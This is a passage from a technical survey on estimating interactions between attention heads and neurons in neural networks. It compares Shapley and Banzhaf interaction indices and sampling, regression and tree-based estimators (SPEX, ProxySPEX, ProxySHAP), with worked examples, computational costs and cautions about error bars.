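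Even if neurons are good units, they can still split as models get larger. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a single neuron for cars in a small version is replaced by several neurons for particular kinds of car in a larger one. This makes pair scores from models of different sizes hard to compare.

Readable neurons can also have many interactions. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which suggests that groups matter more than single neurons or pairs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, but the number in use is still large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss below 2.9%. From the smallest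 to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold, so the number of pairs rose about 400-fold.

### A game without the model's output

Some studies use the vocabulary of interactions for a game that does not involve the model's behaviour. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) treats the heads in a layer as players and calculates the scores without ablating any of them. The value of a coalition is the joint entropy of its heads' attention patterns, a measure of how unpredictable they are across 500 mathematics problems. Each pattern records only which position gets the most attention.

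A pair's score is its mutual information, which measures how much one head's pattern reveals about the other's and can't be negative. Every triple that Bouchaffra calculated in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama had a negative score, which the paper interprets as redundancy among heads. But two heads can attend to the same word and copy different information from it, so their effects on the output add. Two heads with different patterns can also be redundant, in that each can compensate if the other is removed.

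The paper's signs are also inconsistent. If v is the entropy, the Möbius coefficient of a pair is minus its mutual information. The reported signs for pairs and triples fit v = −entropy, but the paper's importance score for a head adds the head's positive entropy to half the sum of its pair scores.

The scores may give little information about the heads. Nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer score about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the largest entropy that 500 examples can give. If every problem produced a unique pattern in every head, every pair would get this score and every triple would get a negative one, whether or not the heads were related. Unique patterns could also explain the reported score of −5.403 for three heads in GPT-2, if one head has an entropy of 5.403 and the other two have a unique pattern for each problem.

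Bouchaffra tested the importance scores by removing heads from GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. This is some evidence that the scores help rank single heads, but testing whether two heads interact would require measuring the output with each head removed alone and with both removed.

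## Estimating interactions in networks with many components

Measuring every coalition of ten heads takes 1,024 runs, each of which evaluates one coalition on all the prompts. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) coalitions, so researchers can only estimate scores that average over contexts.

Scores for one fixed context take far fewer runs. To get the noising score of every pair, the analyst runs the intact network, then ablates each head alone and each pair together, which takes 1 + 144 + 10,296 = 10,441 runs. The Möbius coefficients of all single heads and pairs take the same number of runs, but the analyst starts from the fully ablated network and restores heads alone and in pairs. The pair scores of the Shapley-Taylor index (STII) also take this many runs if the maximum order ℓ is at least 3.

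| Heads | Pairs | Triples | Runs for all singles and pairs in one context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 325 | 2,600 | 352 |
| 96 | 4,560 | 142,880 | 4,657 |
| 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | 10,441 |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | 178,433,024 | 524,801 |

Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds per run for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 120 questions and one H100 GPU. At that speed, 10,441 runs take five hours. Testing every pair of the model's 1,024 heads would take ten days, and adding every triple would take almost ten years.

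### Sampling orders and coalitions

Permutation sampling follows directly from the definitions of the Shapley-type indices. To estimate the STII of pairs (ℓ = 2), the analyst draws a random order in which to restore the components and uses four runs per pair to measure the pair's discrete derivative just before its first member is restored. The analyst then averages the results over many orders.

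Different pairs share many of these runs, but one order still takes 10,441 runs for 144 heads and gives only one derivative per pair. The Shapley interaction index (SII) restores both members of a pair together, so the usual method uses only pairs that are adjacent in the order. Each order then takes 288 runs and covers 143 pairs, so an average of one derivative per pair takes 72 orders, or 20,736 runs.

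SHAP-IQ uses every run for every group. It treats an index as a weighted sum of the values v(T), and estimates this sum from m sampled coalitions:

$$\hat I(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{(-1)^{|S \setminus T_k|}\; w(|T_k \setminus S|)}{P(T_k)}\; v(T_k)$$

Here w is the index's weight on a context of the given size, and P(T) is the probability of drawing T. The sign is positive if an even number of the group's members are ablated.

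This estimator's error depends on the size of v, even if there are no interactions. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.6 whichever heads are ablated. Every interaction is then 0, but each pair's estimated Banzhaf interaction index (BII) from 5,000 uniformly drawn coalitions would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.034, because the plus and minus signs rarely balance exactly. Subtracting a constant from v first would remove this particular error.

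SVARM-IQ, which Thies and colleagues include in their comparison of estimators, reduces the error by stratified sampling. It sorts coalitions by size and by which members of the group they contain, averages v within each class, and combines the averages using the index's weights. If v is constant, the averages cancel exactly.

### Regression

Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf are coefficients of a best-fitting polynomial, so an analyst can estimate them by fitting that polynomial to a sample of coalitions. KernelSHAP-IQ similarly uses weighted regression to estimate SII. Thies and colleagues describe KernelSHAP-IQ as accurate but computationally demanding, because it needs enough runs to fit many terms. With 144 heads and ℓ = 2, a polynomial has 10,441 coefficients, and ordinary least squares needs at least that many runs. A LASSO penalty, which pushes small coefficients to zero, can reduce the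 number of runs needed if few pairs interact.

Tsai and colleagues compared regression for Faith-Shap with permutation sampling for STII and SII. They counted the evaluations each method needed before the mean squared error of its pair scores fell below 0.001:

| Index and method | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, regression with LASSO | 887 | 894 |
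| STII, permutation sampling | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII, permutation sampling | 3,960 | 10,422 |

This comparison is imperfect because each method was judged against the exact value of its own index. These values can differ in size and in how much the derivatives vary between contexts, so the same error threshold may be harder to reach for one index than for another.

The penalty also gave the regression an advantage over permutation sampling, because it helps when most true scores are near zero. The threshold is easy to meet in such cases. If one of a review's 105 word pairs had a score of 0.3 and the rest had 0, an estimate of zero for every pair would meet it. The results therefore show that penalised regression is efficient when interactions are sparse, but not that Faith-Shap inherently takes a third to a quarter of the computation the other indices need.

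### The Fourier form of the Banzhaf index

The Fourier coefficient of a group T is a signed average of v over all coalitions:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

For a pair, the sign is positive when both members are intact or both are ablated, and negative when only one is intact. In Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, the conversion to BII is

$$I_{\text{BII}}(T) = (-2)^{|T|}\, F(T)$$

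In the three-head circuit, where v is 6 for AC, BC and ABC and 0 otherwise, the Fourier coefficient of A and B is (−6 − 6 + 6)/8 = −0.75, so their BII is 4 × (−0.75) = −3, as before. (The conversion table in Butler and colleagues has −2F(T) for groups of every size, but this is correct only for single components.)

BII therefore needs only one Fourier coefficient, while SII also depends on larger groups:

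$$I_{\text{SII}}(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{\substack{R \supseteq S \\ |R|-|S| \text{ even}}} \frac{F(R)}{|R|-|S|+1}$$

With 96 heads, each pair belongs to 4,371 groups of four. The sum that gives the pair's SII includes the coefficients of all these groups, so many small errors can add up.

Uniform masking, which keeps each component with probability 1/2, suits BII partly because BII weights all contexts equally, so one uniform sample has the right mix of contexts for every group. Thies and colleagues prove that if coalitions are drawn in proportion to an index's weights for a group of size s, the variance of the SHAP-IQ estimate is at most 4ˢ/m times the largest squared value of v, however many components there are. Uniform masking achieves this bound for every group under BII, but the ideal sampling distribution for SII differs from group to group. If the analyst draws all coalition sizes equally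 often, the bound for SII grows in proportion to n for pairs and to n² for triples.

Uniform masks also contain little information about nearly intact networks. Almost all of 5,000 uniform masks of 96 heads leave between 30 and 66 heads intact. SII gives more than half of its weight to contexts outside this range, so estimating it from these masks requires extrapolation.

### Finding interactions without listing them

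SPEX searches for the largest Fourier coefficients without testing every group. It assumes that only a few are large, and works as follows:

1. Create eight on-off switches, and assign each component a random subset of them. A component is masked if an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 switch settings give 256 masks.
2. Run the model on these masks and take the Fourier transform of the outputs. This gives 256 sums, each combining the coefficients of many groups. If the large coefficients are few, some sums contain only one of them.
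3. Repeat the runs with a fixed set of components flipped in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped components. The pattern of sign changes over many such sets identifies the group. The sets come from an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs do not prevent identification.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other sums, which may leave only one large coefficient in some of those too, and repeat.

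Kang and colleagues use three independent assignments of switches. For 93 to 215 players, which includes GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this takes 31,488 runs. Using six switches instead of eight cuts this to 7,872 runs but leaves more large coefficients mixed together. The method in an earlier paper, *Learning to Understand*, searches for Möbius coefficients instead. Kang and colleagues report that it fails in practice because noise builds up in that basis.

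SPEX has been tested on language models, with words or sentences as players. For film reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX explained 93% of the variation in output across random masks, compared with 90% for Faith-Banzhaf with pairs, 82% for Faith-Shap with pairs and 68% for a linear fit. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, where the other interaction methods required too much computation, SPEX explained 71% and a linear fit 59%. But for questions about texts of 32 to 63 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with pairs explained slightly more than SPEX (59% against 57%).

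The test masks were drawn uniformly, which favours methods that weight coalitions equally. Some of the competing scores were also poor estimates. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, third-order STII had an average R² of −711, far worse than always predicting the mean.

### Boosted trees as a stand-in for the network

ProxySPEX uses about a tenth as many runs of the network as SPEX for a similar fit. It runs the network on uniformly random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees, without running the network again.

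Suppose a tree outputs 6 if heads A and C are both intact and 0 otherwise, splitting first on C and then on A. At each split, half the sum of the two branches gives the terms without the head being split on, and half their difference gives the terms with it. In the branch where C is intact, the constant is 3 and the coefficient of A is −3. The other branch is always 0, so half the difference between the branches gives a coefficient of 1.5 for A and C together. Their BII is therefore 4 × 1.5 = 6, which is the correct value for an AND gate that outputs 6.

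Trees find an interaction most easily if its members also matter separately or in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues found this hierarchical structure for film reviews and captioned images. When they removed one member from a group with one of the largest coefficients, the smaller group also had one of the largest coefficients in over 80% of cases.

ProxySPEX does worse without this structure, as the researchers confirmed on artificial functions made of ten random five-component interactions with no smaller terms. In a parity circuit, for example, no single split improves the prediction, so the training algorithm is no more likely to start with a relevant component than an irrelevant one. ProxySPEX could therefore miss a real interaction because its components have no separate effects.

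### Attention heads in Llama

In their ProxySPEX study of attention heads in Llama, Butler and colleagues used 231 multiple-choice questions on American history. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they sampled 5,000 random sets of heads and measured accuracy on 120 questions with the group's other heads zero-ablated.

They then used the fitted trees to search for the set of heads of a given size that would give the highest predicted accuracy if kept. They compared this set with one chosen by LASSO, which scored heads without interactions, and with the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. On the other 111 questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than both alternatives for all three layer groups and at all three pruning levels.

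This is good evidence that accounting for interactions helps in choosing which heads to prune, because a method that scored each head separately chose worse sets from the same measurements. The size of the advantage is less certain, because with 111 questions an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. All methods were tested on the same questions, though, so the comparison between them is more precise than that.

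The study also found that interactions, especially within a layer, accounted for a much larger share of the squared Fourier coefficients in deeper layers. Pair counts alone do not explain this pattern, since each group has about twice as many across-layer pairs as within-layer pairs. The ablation method may partly explain it. After setting heads to zero, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the remaining heads in each layer by 32 divided by the number kept. Removing one head therefore scales up the outputs of all the other remaining heads in its layer.

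This rescaling can create interactions between heads whose effects are additive. Suppose two heads each contribute 1 to the output and the other 30 in their layer contribute nothing. If 15 of the others are intact, restoring one of the two heads adds 32/16 = 2, and restoring both adds 64/17 = 3.76. Their discrete derivative is therefore 3.76 − 2 − 2 = −0.24, whereas without rescaling it would be 0. These artefacts occur only between heads in the same layer. They may not explain the increase with depth, but repeating the study without rescaling would show how much of it remains.

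Several questions about mechanism remain open. Squared coefficients have no sign, so they don't distinguish synergy from redundancy. The measure was accuracy, which can produce interactions even among heads that contribute additively to the logits. The random sets typically left about half the heads intact, so the fitted interactions may not describe the complete model well. A good choice of heads to prune also doesn't reveal what information those heads pass to each other.

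### Correcting the stand-in

If the trees do not match the network, exact scores calculated from the trees will still be wrong. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, adds an optional correction for this proxy bias:

$$\hat I(S) = I_{\text{trees}}(S) + \hat I_{\text{residual}}(S)$$

The second term is a SHAP-IQ estimate of the same index for the difference between the network's outputs and the trees' predictions. Because the indices are linear, the two terms would add up to the correct score if this estimate were exact.

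ProxySHAP also calculates the first term differently. A mask reaches a leaf of a tree if all components in some set R are intact and all components in another set L are ablated. If the leaf's output is c and all members of S appear in L or R, the leaf contributes

$$\frac{(-1)^{|S \cap L|}\, c}{2^{\,|L|+|R|-|S|}}$$

to the BII of S. Similar formulas cover the other indices. This is usually faster than first extracting Fourier coefficients, by a factor of between 2 and more than 10,000 in the researchers' tests.

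ProxySHAP usually had a lower error than all five earlier methods it was compared with, often by several orders of magnitude. The test games came from 54 datasets, including tables, images, text and molecules, and had up to 1,776 players. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better for pairwise SII in games with about 30 players and many runs.

These results are encouraging for circuits, but none of the games used heads or neurons as players. In most of the games with more than 25 players, the models being explained were themselves boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based method. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model, but exact answers for those came mainly from games with at most 35 players or from artificial games with few interactions. A study of attention heads like the one in Llama has 96 players, and the exact answer isn't known.

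The correction reduces bias but adds sampling noise, so it can make scores worse. With 35,000 coalitions, it improved pairwise SII scores in games with up to 90 players, but improved pairwise BII scores only in games with up to about 35. It made scores for triples worse in games with more than 30 players. The researchers recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of coalitions is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where k is the largest group size.

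### Error bars and false positives

A pair score can be wrong because the analyst sampled too few coalitions or too few prompts, and adding more coalitions does not make up for too few prompts, or the reverse. In the Llama study, all 5,000 runs used the same 120 questions. More coalitions would make the scores more precise for those questions, but not for history questions in general. An analyst can save the result for each question, resample both questions and coalitions, and recompute the scores on each resample to get an error bar that covers both sources of error.

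When a score is measured in one fixed context, only the prompts vary. If the four measurements behind a pair's derivative had independent errors of equal size, the derivative's standard error would be twice that of a single measurement. Using the same prompts in all four runs usually reduces this error, and calculating the derivative separately for each prompt gives the standard error directly.

With so many pairs, some will look significant by chance. If no two heads in GPT-2 small interacted, a 5% significance test would flag about 515 of the 10,296 pairs, and the largest score would typically be about four standard errors from zero. A Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% by requiring a score to be at least about 4.6 standard errors from zero for pairs and 5.3 for triples. Controlling the expected share of false positives among the reported pairs is less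 strict, and suits cases where a few false positives are acceptable.

For BII, this threshold can be stated as a share of the variance across coalitions, because a pair's squared Fourier coefficient is the variance it accounts for. With 10,441 uniform masks and a simple signed average, a pair must account for about 0.2% of the variance to pass, so at most about 500 pairs can pass. A regression that explains 90% of the variance, mostly through single heads, would lower the threshold to about 0.02%. This is a strong reason to use regression or trees even for indices that have simple unbiased estimators.

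Small error bars do not rule out missed interactions. If 26 heads work in series, a sample of 10,441 uniform masks has only a 0.02% chance of including the one coalition that works. Almost every such sample therefore contains only outputs of 0, and any method would estimate every score as 0 with no apparent uncertainty. Trees can also give exact zeros for pairs that never appear on the same path, which may only mean that the training algorithm did not try them together.

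ProxySHAP's residuals are unreliable for error bars, because the method uses the same coalitions to train the trees and to correct them. The trees may fit those coalitions better than new ones, which would make the residuals too small. Thies and colleagues found that using separate coalitions for the two steps made the scores less accurate, so an analyst would do better to use the full sample for both and collect new data to check the results.

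New data also matter because the highest scores in a large search tend to be overestimates. Measuring the derivatives of ten promising pairs in 200 new contexts each takes 8,000 runs, or just under four hours at the speed of the Llama study. If the contexts are sampled using the chosen index's weights, the average derivative for each pair is an unbiased estimate of its index that doesn't depend on the trees. The individual derivatives also show whether the interaction changes sign between contexts.
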